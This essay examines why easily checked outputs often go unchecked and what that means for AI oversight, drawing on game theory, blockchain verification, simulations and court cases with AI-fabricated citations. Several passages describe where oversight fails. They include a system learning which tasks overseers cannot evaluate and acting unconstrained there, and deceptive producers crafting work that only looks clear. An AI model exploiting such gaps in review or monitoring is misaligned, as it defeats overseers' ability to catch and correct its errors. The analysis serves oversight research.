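# Why Outputs That Are Easy to Check Often Go Unchecked, and What This Means for AI Oversight

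## What plans for overseeing AI assume about checking

Scalable oversight is a set of methods for supervising AI systems on work that their human supervisors could not do, or could not easily judge, without help. To train a model, developers have people compare its answers, then adjust it towards the answers those people prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad. Jan Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, expected that to end because models take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with them. Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of a model that writes an entire code base with subtle bugs that a human reader would miss. The hope is that other AI systems can help people evaluate such work.

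Rohin Shah, in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, would like everyone to stop using the term because people use it in conflicting ways. But the methods it refers to share the idea that evaluation should be easier than generation, as Leike (2024) points out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Generation means producing a piece of work. Evaluation includes verification, or checking, which means finding out whether the finished work is correct. The reviewer is the person or AI system whose job is to accept or reject the work, and is called the overseer when the work comes from an AI.

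That idea concerns what an overseer could do, not whether overseers actually check. The evidence on whether they check comes from courts, hospitals, audit firms and software teams as well as from AI laboratories.

### Why checking looks easier than producing

The usual illustration is sudoku. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a sudoku takes a long time to solve, because the solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, but that checking a solution is trivial. Checking a finished nine-by-nine grid takes 27 small inspections, one for each row, column and box, to confirm that each contains every digit from 1 to 9.

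Computer scientists call the class of problems with this feature NP. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, the problem must have a checking procedure V such that the answer for an instance x is "yes" exactly when some evidence w makes V(x, w) accept. The length of w and the running time of V must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of x. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve within such a time limit without being given w. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

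Leike applies the principle well beyond computer science. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can work out which smartphone to buy without knowing how to build one. Leike concedes that there are exceptions, including some in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. The case that matters most to Leike is alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The plan is for AI to do much of that research while people judge the results, and Leike thinks judging it is easier than doing it.

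### Easier, easy, and done

People who plan AI oversight tend to conflate three claims: that checking an output takes less effort than producing it, that checking is easy in absolute terms, and that somebody will do it. Researchers have argued at length about the first two, but much less about the third.

The appeal to NP can show at most that checking is easier than producing when checking is already easy, because a problem is in NP only if its answers can be checked quickly. For other problems, checking can be harder than producing. For example, anyone can write a one-line program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

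Defenders of the principle answer that an overseer can set the terms, for example by rejecting an obscure program and asking for one that clearly halts. A flaw that takes weeks to find may also take only minutes to confirm once someone points it out, which is why so many proposals have one AI search another's work for flaws. Critics reply that a deceptive producer will look for work that seems clear but isn't. They add that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the referee to catch every problem. Some defenders accept this and say that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a deceptive producer. That standard is reasonable, but meeting it requires someone to actually check the work.

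In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) tries to identify the one belief that separates him from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose ideas underlie several of the proposals below. His best guess is that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy, whereas Wentworth thinks it is generally hard. He uses household products as evidence. If he picked a keyboard, a water bottle or a refrigerator at random and researched it in depth, he expects he would usually find it bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to spend money fixing problems that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects alignment work from AI systems to disappoint similarly, because the people who delegate it don't know what to pay attention to.

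Christiano's defenders objected that Wentworth had swapped one claim for another, since a refrigerator can have defects its buyer can't see and still be far easier to judge than to build. One commenter under the essay added that a shopper with little time can do well enough without identifying every improvement that a large research effort would find. Another commenter argued in the opposite direction, pointing to problems that have no quick check at all. If a product needs a hundred workers each to do their part correctly and it fails at launch, a worker who built one connector may be unable to tell, even in hindsight, whether that connector was at fault.

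The objection seems right. Wentworth's household goods are evidence against the claim that checking is easy, but not against the claim that it is easier than doing the work. This helps someone planning oversight only a little, because an overseer needs checks that fit into a working day, and a check that is much easier than a year of work can still take a month.

Wentworth describes the defects in his goods as "nonobvious or nonsalient". Buyers miss a nonobvious defect even when they inspect the goods, but they may miss a nonsalient one because they never think to inspect, even if doing so would have been simple. We can't determine how often that happens from findings about how difficult checking is.

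It is easy to assume, without noticing, that people will check whatever they could check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) starts from factoring, where recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Cook then calls generative AI notoriously unreliable, but treats this as tolerable where verifying is far easier than generating. That assumes someone does verify. The assumption is safe if a program multiplies the two numbers every time, but a person who could multiply them may be busy, bored or trusting, or may have nothing to gain from checking work that is nearly always right. People also sometimes do hard checks. Wentworth and Christiano once argued at length over the flaws of single-hose portable air conditioners, which few buyers would do.

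### From a good check to a stopped error

A simple product keeps these matters apart:

chance that review stops an error = check rate × detection rate × chance that someone acts on the finding

The check rate is the share of outputs that the reviewer checks. The detection rate is the share of errors in those outputs that the reviewer finds. The last factor covers what happens after an error is found, since the reviewer can still let it through or report it to someone who does nothing.

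Suppose a reviewer checks half of the outputs and finds 90% of the errors in them, and someone acts on 90% of those findings. Review then stops 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 41%, of all errors. Out of 1,000 errors, 500 are in outputs nobody checked, the reviewer misses 50, nobody acts on 45 that the reviewer found, and the remaining 405 are stopped. If the reviewer found every error in the outputs they checked, the share stopped would rise only to 45%. If they instead checked 90% of the outputs and still found 90% of the errors in them, it would rise to 73%.

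The factors can be multiplied even if they are not independent, because each one applies only to the errors that got through the step before. But the check rate must be the share of *faulty* outputs that the reviewer checks. A reviewer who chooses well what to check may look at 10% of all outputs but half of the faulty ones, so a low overall check rate can be sensible.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) suggest a similar formula, coverage times detection times remediation, as a rough measure for organisations that have no better way to evaluate their supervision of AI.

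Research on scalable oversight has mostly studied the middle factor, detection. In a 2023 talk, Leike recommended one experiment above everything else he discussed. Researchers take a real answer from a model, insert a flaw, show evaluators either the original or the altered version, and measure whether they find the flaw, with and without AI help. The design is useful because the researchers know where the flaw is even on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. But the evaluators' job is to look for a flaw, so the check rate stays near 100%. The results therefore apply to ordinary work only where people look as hard as they do in the trial.

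### Where each proposal needs someone to look

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the main model to score well with the reward model, which does the scoring automatically. Before that, when raters compare answers, they choose whether to check them. They can look up the facts in both answers or simply pick the one that reads better. Either way, the record shows only a preference, so the reward model learns from careless choices as well as careful ones unless the developer corrects for careless raters.

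AI-written critiques use a machine to search for errors. Leike's 2024 talk describes work in which people inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions and wrote down what each bug was, and the team trained a critic model to point such bugs out. The critic missed markedly fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did, at least among bugs of the kind it had trained on. Human judges who had the critic's help were better on average at telling working code from broken code, but the difference could have been noise, and Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". A critic can run on every output automatically, but a person still has to choose to read the critique, go to the line in question and see whether the bug is real. A developer can remove that step by accepting the critic's verdict, but then the check depends entirely on how good the critic is.

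Debate sets two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Shah thinks a main point of the method is to oversee claims well without giving the judge an understanding of them. In an exchange on the Alignment Forum, Shah gives the example of a boss who has to decide whether a box can produce electricity forever and has never heard that perpetual motion is impossible. The skeptical debater can break this principle into smaller claims until one of them is a prediction about an experiment the boss can perform. The debaters do the searching, and training gives each of them a reason to expose the other's mistakes, but the boss still has to make one small check by running the experiment.

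People may not have time to give even this much attention. Aaron Scher, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the original debate paper, *AI Safety via Debate*: "We may lack enough human time to judge every debate". The paper proposes training models to predict the human verdict. These models would then judge most debates, and people would judge only the ones the models learn from. Checking those carefully would still be voluntary, and if people skim them, the models will learn to reward arguments that persuade people who skim.

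Task decomposition splits a large problem into pieces small enough to handle. In HCH, Christiano's model of delegation, a person does a little work and passes subquestions to a few AI systems, which do the same in turn, until the pieces are small enough to answer directly. Someone has to accept each answer that comes back up. With four subquestions at each of three levels, there are 84 such answers, and the person at the top sees four. Whether the other 80 are checked depends on how the designer builds the tree of subquestions. The designer can make checking automatic by having each system test the answers it receives before passing them on.

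Leike's version of recursion trains an assistant on tasks that people can evaluate, uses it to help them evaluate harder ones, and repeats the process. Leike imagines evaluating the assistant only with some probability, so some of its work goes unchecked by design. Such sampling can work well, but Leike warns that a system may become better than its overseers at identifying which tasks they can evaluate, and act without constraint on the rest.

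Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions is the proposal that depends most on voluntary checking. An agent is an AI system that acts, such as by running commands, sending messages or changing files, and its designers may require it to ask a person before certain steps. The software can require a click, but it cannot make the person read what they are approving. Some protections do not depend on a person choosing to check. A fixed limit can block an action outright, tests can run on every change to a program, and a second model can monitor what the agent does. Manheim and Homewood think that tests are worth more than a person watching in real time when code changes in complex systems, because even the developers of such systems often do not understand what a change will affect. In these systems, the detection rate would be low even with a diligent overseer.

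### Oversight that exists on paper

Manheim and Homewood argue more broadly that people who write about AI policy often invoke human oversight as a safeguard without showing that it takes place or that it could work. They cite the claim, made in the EU's AI Act and in commentary on it, that oversight makes it possible to regulate AI systems' decisions. They object that this claim is "asserted without evidence" and without a clear account of what oversight requires. Some systems, they say, include a person only "to check a box", and the design neither enables nor respects that person's judgment. They list ways a person in this position fails, including alert fatigue, boredom and loss of skill.

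They propose shifting the burden of proof to developers. A developer who claims that people supervise a system should document the method, the risks it addresses, what the people do, the conditions under which this can work and the ways it can fail. Without this documentation, they write, the claim looks no different from "performative safety-washing". Their paper, a critical review of other work with an added framework, makes a good case that a written oversight procedure is poor evidence of checking. It doesn't count how often overseers skip their checks, so it doesn't show how far practice usually falls short of procedure.

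They also don't want everything checked. A bank can let some frauds through and reverse the payments later. They think an overseer arguably has little to prevent in a text game such as AI Dungeon, where a model makes up the story as the player goes along. But they warn that developers can easily call a product harmless without thinking about what it does, and they ask anyone who leaves out oversight for these reasons to say so openly and give the costs and benefits.

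## Theory: when a reviewer gains by not checking

The person who decides whether to check an output usually does all the work of checking but bears only part of the loss that a check could prevent. This is enough to make reviewers skip many checks, even if they are all competent, well informed and alert.

### One reviewer deciding alone

Let p be the probability that an output contains an error, d the detection rate, l the loss the reviewer personally suffers if an error gets through, and c the cost of the check in time and effort. The reviewer pays c every time, but avoids the loss only when there is an error and the check finds it, which happens with probability p × d. A reviewer who weighs nothing else gains by checking only if

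p × d × l > c

Suppose a check takes $2 worth of time and finds 90% of errors, and each missed error costs the reviewer $500. Checking saves the reviewer money only if more than 1 output in 225 is faulty, because 2 ÷ (0.9 × 500) = 1/225. If the same error costs everyone together, customers included, $50,000, the check is worth making overall if more than 1 output in 22,500 is faulty. Between these two rates, the reviewer gains by skipping a check that is worth making overall. If 1 output in 1,000 is faulty, for example, the $2 check prevents an average loss of 45 cents for the reviewer and $45 for everyone together.

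A more reliable producer can cause more faulty outputs to reach customers. If 1 output in 200 is faulty, this reviewer checks everything and misses a tenth of the errors, so 1 output in 2,000 reaches customers with an error. If the producer improves until only 1 in 250 is faulty, the reviewer stops checking and every error gets through, so faulty outputs reach customers eight times as often.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a fuller version of this decision, in which nobody has a bias or a false belief. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the system and check the result with as much effort as they like. More effort finds more errors, with diminishing returns, and a worker who finds one has to redo the task. The employer judges only the outcome. In the paper's illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the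 time and the AI 65%. For a worker whose effort in doing the task counts as a loss of 2.5 units, working by hand is worth 2 units to the worker and 6.75 to the employer, while using the AI without checking is worth 3.1 and 4.9. A worker who is poor at spotting errors will use the AI and check nothing, because checking would bring too little for the effort.

The change can also be sudden, because a worker in the model delegates either all of the work or none. With the same numbers, a poor checker whose own cost is 1.3 units does all the work by hand, while one whose cost is 1.5 units delegates all of it and checks nothing. An employer may therefore never see the gradual decline in care they are watching for.

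*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also treats review of AI-written code as a decision that weighs effort against benefit. It cites a study of overreliance in which people engaged more when verifying took less effort (c in the rule above) or when the consequences of an error were more salient (l). The book's advice is that "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance". Accepting takes one click, so this makes sense only if the comparison also counts the loss the reviewer expects from errors. A designer who wants more checking can therefore raise that loss as well as speed up the check.

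### When the producer can cut corners

So far we have assumed a fixed error rate. But a contractor who knows that nobody checks may do worse work, and then the error rate depends on how often the work is checked. Economists study this as the inspection game.

Let g be what the producer gains from cutting a corner that nobody catches, and F the penalty if the reviewer catches it. If the reviewer checks a share q of outputs, the chance of being caught is q × d. Cutting the corner is worth (1 − qd) × g − qd × F on average. This is zero when

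q × d = g / (g + F)

Producers are better off being honest if the reviewer checks more often than this, and they always cut corners if the reviewer checks less often. For the reviewer, checking is still worthwhile only when p exceeds c / (d × l). In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing what it does. The producer therefore cuts corners at the rate that leaves the reviewer indifferent between checking and not checking, and the reviewer checks at the rate that leaves the producer indifferent between being honest and cutting corners.

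With the reviewer from before, a gain of $100 and a penalty of $900, the results are as follows.

| What changes | Error rate | Check rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: c = $2, d = 0.9, l = $500, F = $900 | 1 in 225 | 11.1% |
| The check costs $1 | 1 in 450 | 11.1% |
| The reviewer's loss from a missed error is $50,000 | 1 in 22,500 | 11.1% |
| The penalty for the producer is $1,900 | 1 in 225 | 5.6% |

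Halving the effort a check takes halves the error rate but leaves the check rate unchanged. When checking first becomes easier, the reviewer checks more, so producers take more care. Errors then become rarer until even the easier check is barely worth making, and the reviewer returns to the old rate. Anyone who judged a new checking tool by how often people used it would therefore conclude that it had failed.

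According to Spengler's summary, George Tsebelis showed that if inspectors respond to offenders, a higher penalty lowers the inspection rate and leaves the offence rate unchanged. Gary Becker's earlier economic theory of crime, published in 1968, implied that harsher penalties deter offenders, but Tsebelis showed that this holds only if the chance of detection is fixed. In the table, doubling the total at stake for the producer only lets the reviewer halve the amount of checking.

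Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the game to two language models, a solver that answers and an auditor that can flag the answer. In equilibrium, the solver's error rate depends only on the auditor's incentives, and the audit rate depends only on the solver's. Their version also penalizes the auditor for false alarms, which makes auditing less attractive and so raises the error rate. Models that learn step by step will not in general settle at the equilibrium, so they use a controller that keeps changing the rewards during training. On programming benchmarks, this reduced the solver's hallucinations by 52% relative to their best baseline.

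In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues review, higher punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts. But offenders responded to penalties more than the theory allows, so tougher penalties were more useful than the table suggests. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) argues that the paradox can also disappear in theory, if strategies are modeled as spreading through a finite population. The result about easier checks comes from the same indifference condition as the result about penalties, so it deserves the same caution and is more a warning about interpreting check rates than a forecast.

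### The verifier's dilemma

Research on blockchains describes a stark version of this problem. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together without a central authority, and each computer is supposed to check what the others add. On Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, the computers that added new blocks of transactions, called miners, earned money for adding blocks but not for checking other miners' blocks. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) explains that miners might therefore skip checks that take a long time, to get ahead in the race to add the next block.

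In the verifier's dilemma, if checking deters all cheating, reviewers have nothing to find. Checking then wastes their effort, so they approve everything without looking. But once they do that, nothing deters producers from cheating.

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, state it as a theorem with three conditions:

- a reviewer reports only "success" or "fail";
- an honest piece of work always passes an honest check;
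- an honest check costs something.

Under these conditions, no scheme of rewards and penalties has a pure-strategy equilibrium in which the producer and the reviewers are all honest. In a pure strategy, a player does the same thing every time instead of choosing at random.

Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the producer is honest and the reviewer checks. Because the producer is honest, an honest check always ends in "success". A reviewer who reports "success" without checking therefore receives the same payment and saves the cost of the check. The reviewer gains by not checking, so no such equilibrium exists.

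The theorem allows an equilibrium in which producers sometimes cheat and reviewers sometimes check, as in the inspection game. The remaining error rate is tiny if a check costs little compared with the loss it would prevent. A bigger bounty for catching a cheat cannot remove the problem altogether. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* that for any fixed bounty, there is some rate of cheating below which a reviewer does best to check nothing. With a $2 check that finds every error and a $1,000 bounty, that rate is 1 in 500.

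*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models a system that accepts batches of transactions unless someone challenges them, typically within seven days. The producer puts down a deposit, and a checker who proves an error receives half of it. In the paper's example, a successful theft is worth 24 times the deposit, and searching for errors costs a twenty-fourth of it. For the producer to be indifferent between cheating and honesty, the checker must search 96% of the time. For the checker to be indifferent between searching and not, the producer must cheat 1 time in 12. Landis gives a different solution, in which the producer is honest about 70% of the time, but this can't be an equilibrium because a checker facing so much cheating would do better to search always. Under either solution, full honesty and full checking can't be sustained together.

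*Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of ten equal miners, nine of whom verify every block. If verifying takes 3.18 seconds and a new block appears every 12 seconds, the tenth miner can raise its share of the rewards from 10% to about 12.2% by not verifying. Spreading the verification over four processors cuts this advantage roughly in half. Alharby and colleagues judged that the effect was still small on Ethereum as it then worked, but would grow as blocks got larger. In a 2023 paper, Landis wrote that the dilemma was not yet a practical problem for the systems the paper covered, because a central operator still produced their batches.

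### Proposed cures

When errors become too rare to be worth looking for, one remedy is to plant some. If an organisation plants an error in 1 output in 50, and a $2 check finds 90% of the planted errors, checking pays for itself once the reward for each find exceeds about $111, even if the producers never make a mistake. The reward has to depend on finding the error, since a reviewer can otherwise ignore planted errors as safely as real ones.

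Planting mistakes also has problems. Landis points out that reviewers may learn which producers make the deliberate mistakes and check only their work. Somebody also has to bear the cost of the mistakes. In *Proof-of-Learning*, where reviewers verify that someone trained an AI model as promised, the planted fakes are hard to make. A mostly honest fake requires almost as much computation as real training. A single spot check exposes a mostly bogus one, so reviewers gain nothing from checking it thoroughly.

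The paper's solution is to put harmless marks in honest work. The producer trains some stages of the model with a different, pre-arranged source of random numbers, and the reviewer earns a reward for each such stage. The reviewer must also say which of two kinds each mark is, so a reviewer who guesses will be wrong half the time and penalized for it. The theorem does not apply to this scheme because the report contains more than "success" or "fail".

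For a similar purpose, Landis suggests hidden rewards, called Easter eggs, that a proper search would find but a blind guess would not. They give reviewers a reason to check even when all the work is honest, provided their average value makes up for the effort of searching. But it is hard to hide something that can be found only by looking for errors, and reviewers who can search for the eggs alone will learn to do that. Simply paying reviewers for their time fails because someone would have to check whether they had searched.

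Peer prediction is for cases where nobody can look up the right answer. It pays each reviewer according to how their report compares with those of other reviewers. *It Takes Two* combines peer prediction with planted marks and sets the payments so that, if the others are honest, a reviewer earns a positive amount only by checking and reporting truthfully. In the worked example, this holds as long as fewer than about 4.5% of producers cheat.

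The weak point is the assumption that the other reviewers are honest. In that example, measured in units of the cost of checking one stage, two honest reviewers each earn about 0.28 on average after costs. If both report "honest" without looking, they each earn about 2.1, and neither gains by being the first to start checking. The paper's guarantees against collusion cover only groups that are a small fraction of all reviewers. It treats colluders who make one check and copy the result as fairly benign, because at least one of them looked. That seems right for stopping errors, but anyone counting on several independent opinions would get only one.

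Another approach is to require evidence that reviewers did the check. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking that remote computers ran a language model correctly, each reviewer must commit to the results of their own computation before learning which parts the system will inspect. A reviewer who skipped the computation has almost no chance of producing matching results. This works well when the check is a computation, but a person who reads a report carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves no comparable evidence of having read it.

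Even bounties for catching cheats can fail if the cheat can collect them. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) describes a dishonest producer who challenges their own work through a second account and so avoids any loss. Most of these schemes are easier to run in a workplace than on a blockchain, because employers know who their reviewers are and which errors they planted.

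### Several reviewers and one check

An obvious remedy for an unreliable reviewer is to appoint more of them, but this lets each one hope that another will do the work. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n people receives a benefit b if at least one of them makes a check that costs c. Let x be the probability that any one of them does not check. A person who checks ends up with b − c. A person who doesn't gets b unless all the others also fail to check, which happens with probability x^(n−1). The two choices are equally good when x^(n−1) = c/b, so the chance that nobody checks is

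x^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the effort of checking is a tenth as large as the benefit, a lone reviewer always checks. With two reviewers, each checks 90% of the time, so the chance that neither does is 1%. The chance that no one checks rises to 3.2% with three reviewers and 5.6% with five, since each of five reviewers checks only 44% of the time. It approaches 10% as the group grows.

In review, the benefit of a check is p × d × l, so the problem gets worse as errors get rarer. The cost of the earlier $2 check is a tenth of its benefit when about 1 output in 22 is faulty. At 1 in 100, the benefit is only $4.50, and the chance that neither of two reviewers checks rises to about 20%, although either of them alone would have checked every time. (This assumes that a second check would find nothing the first one missed. If it would find more, the second reviewer has more reason to look.)

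Experiments only partly support this theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people in larger groups volunteered less often, as predicted. But groups with no volunteer became less common as group size grew, which contradicts the theory. They could explain this pattern by assuming some randomness in people's choices. If each person in a large group sometimes volunteers when it isn't in their interest, somebody usually will. *Yes, I'll do it* (2019), a laboratory experiment with groups of 3 to about 100, found that a higher cost of volunteering discouraged volunteers only in the smallest groups.

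*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2022) reports a field experiment on a task much closer to review. The researchers hired more than 2,000 people online to rate forum comments for sentiment and hate speech, then asked for one volunteer per team to rate another batch. Everyone in the team would receive €0.90 if anybody volunteered. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. At those rates, a team of three would have no volunteer about one time in ten, and a team of 30 almost never.

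Those workers did respond to incentives, since more of them volunteered when their bonus depended only on themselves. But the ones who thought a colleague would probably volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, which is the reverse of free-riding. Hillenbrand and colleagues think the workers did not want to look selfish to the employer or to themselves. The workers made this choice once, shortly after doing the same task for pay. A reviewer who faces it forty times a day may feel less embarrassed about skipping a check. The result is therefore better evidence against the exact formula than against free-riding in general.

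### Duty, habit and honest mistakes

People who check for a living often have a professional duty to do so, or would feel ashamed not to. One can add this to the rule as m, the value a reviewer places on having made the check:

p × d × l + m > c

If m is larger than c, the reviewer checks no matter how rare errors are. The verifier's dilemma disappears too, because checking no longer has a net cost. Jain and colleagues make a similar assumption in their blockchain research, that most participants will do a check without pay if it takes very little effort. Habit has a similar effect, because someone who always runs through the same list doesn't estimate p.

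If m doesn't grow with the size of the task, conscientious people will make two-minute checks and skip two-day ones. It is therefore harder to explain in theory why a professional would fail to open a cited source than why nobody reran a year of calculations. Incentives can also work against duty, since an auditor paid by the company under audit may lose more by finding an error than by missing it.

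In the inspection game, producers cut corners on purpose and respond to the check rate. A tired colleague's slip and a language model's fabricated citation don't fit this description. When errors are unintentional, more checking doesn't lead producers to make fewer of them, so only the single reviewer's rule applies. Under that rule, making checks easier *does* raise the check rate, once the effort of checking is less than the loss the reviewer expects to avoid. An AI system in training is somewhere in between. Its developers may penalise the errors they catch, and training then makes those errors less common, whether or not the system reasons about penalties. Agarwal and colleagues use the word "incentive" in this sense.

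All these models also assume that reviewers know the error rate. In practice, a reviewer who has stopped checking has few ways to find out that the rate has risen, so non-checking persists longer than the equations suggest.

### When a low check rate is enough

Skipping a check is the right decision when the check costs more than the total loss to everyone multiplied by the chance that the check would prevent it, so a low check rate is not in itself a failure. In the running example, skipping is right when errors are rarer than 1 in 22,500.

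Even a low rate of checking can deter producers from cutting corners. The reviewer in the inspection game does badly partly because they decide each time whether to check. Suppose an employer instead requires them to check a random 12% of outputs. With a detection rate of 90%, the chance of catching a cut corner is 10.8%, just above the 10% at which cutting corners stops paying. Producers then become honest, and the checks cost an average of 24 cents per output. But once producers are honest, the reviewer has no reason of their own to keep checking, so the arrangement lasts only if someone enforces it.

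The minimum checking rate depends on how much the producer can gain by cheating. Landis derives the same threshold for compulsory random checks and finds that when a theft is worth far more than the deposit, the system has to check nearly everything. If the theft is worth 24 times the deposit, the rate must be above 96%.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) tests spot checks in a simulation where AI agents must support their proposals with specific claims that an overseer can verify. The overseer audited 30% of the time. Safety outcomes were comparable to those of full audits even when each audit verified fewer claims, because the agents could not tell which claims would be checked. Such a result depends on a real penalty and an unpredictable sample.

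Judging a whole batch by a random sample also takes little work. If 5% of a large batch is faulty and each check has a 90% chance of catching an error, a sample of 66 items has a 95% chance of turning up at least one error, whether the batch contains ten thousand items or a million. But sampling offers almost no protection against a rare disaster. If 1 item in 10,000 is faulty, the same sample will turn up an error less than 1% of the time.

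### Cheaper checks or more visible ones

Reviewers may also check less when they see others skip checks. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learn how reliable the AI is from experience and from their peers. On hard tasks with a weak AI, they verify about 29% of the time. If they can also see others accepting answers unchecked, and this makes them more inclined to do the same, verification falls to 4%.

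Biswas then tries three remedies. Cutting the effort of verification to a quarter raises the verification rate only to 12%, and people's choices are on average no better than before. Making people less influenced by others' unchecked use raises the rate to 17%. Making verification visible, so that seeing peers check makes checking more attractive, raises it to 100%.

The simulation compared remedies of very different strength. On a typical hard task, making the check easier saves about 0.11 units of value, while seeing everyone else accept answers unchecked adds up to 0.3 units to the appeal of doing the same. Visible verification is worth up to 1 unit when everyone does it, about nine times as much as the easier check, and Biswas reports that weaker versions of it brought only a partial recovery. Biswas also finds that in this setting overreliance is more sensitive to the effort of verification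 than to any other factor tested.

The AI's quality is fixed in this simulation, so easier checks can raise the check rate, unlike in the inspection game. They raise it only a little because of the social pressure Biswas assumed. Biswas did not use data from real workplaces to set the strength of that pressure, and proposes measuring it by tracking how often people verify AI answers as they see more or less of what their colleagues do.

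## Documents that went out unchecked: court filings and scientific papers

Some checks are so easy that when an error gets through, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked. Looking up a citation is nearly that easy. A legal citation gives the volume and page where a court's decision appears, and a scientific one gives a title, authors and a journal, so anyone can find out in a minute or two whether the source exists. Language models often produce fabricated citations, which are references to cases or papers that don't exist, so courts and journals now receive many documents in which this check would find one.

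Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, runs a free web page where readers can look up a court decision by its citation. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, adds that software developers can use a related service to compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on file. Readers can look up a scientific paper by searching for its title in Google Scholar. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, chose citations for a large study of AI errors because it is unambiguous whether a cited work exists.

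Checking a citation almost always reveals whether it is fabricated, so when a fake one turns up in a finished document, it is usually because nobody checked. But some fake references include a real link to a different paper, and a person who clicks the link without reading the title will miss the mismatch. A search also shows only that a source exists, so someone still has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

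Establishing that a source doesn't exist takes longer than confirming that one does. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2,530 doubtful references from published papers by hand, which took a team of 16 about a month. A reviewer doesn't need to prove that a source doesn't exist, because they can ask the author for a copy. Even so, at two minutes each, checking ten citations in a legal brief takes 20 minutes, and checking the 30 to 50 references in a typical paper takes 60 to 100 minutes.

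### A count of the cases that came to light

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations (material made up by an AI system). The database had 116 entries in late May 2025 (Willison, 2025), about 712 at the end of that year (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

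Most of the entries in that total concern people who represented themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the records on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 concerned self-represented people, 587 involved lawyers, and the rest involved experts, judges and others. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and the 2026 count was 361 by then. Hicks puts the worldwide number involving lawyers at more than 800.

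Lawyers are a better test than self-represented litigants of whether people make easy checks. Self-represented litigants may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that they lack access to commercial legal databases. A lawyer has a professional duty to check and usually has a research subscription.

Charlotin's database includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and, with some exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out fakes that nobody looked up and fakes that a careful lawyer removed before filing. Nobody has counted the filings in which somebody checked every citation, so we can't calculate a check rate from these numbers. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.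 That may well be right, given how many documents courts receive, but the database can't show how many fakes went unnoticed.

### Who could have looked

Individual cases are more informative than the total, because court records often show who handled a document before anyone noticed the fake.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which Roberto Mata sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT, which supplied decisions that no court had issued. Schwartz tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and accepted its answer that it was. Schwartz couldn't practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

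The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court, which couldn't find them either. When the judge ordered copies, Mata's lawyers handed in text that ChatGPT had written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts ten fabrications in all. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "acts of conscious avoidance".

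Schwartz's question to ChatGPT was very unlikely to reveal the error, because ChatGPT had made it. LoDuca did not check at all. The two readers who did examine the filing had no reason to trust its author.

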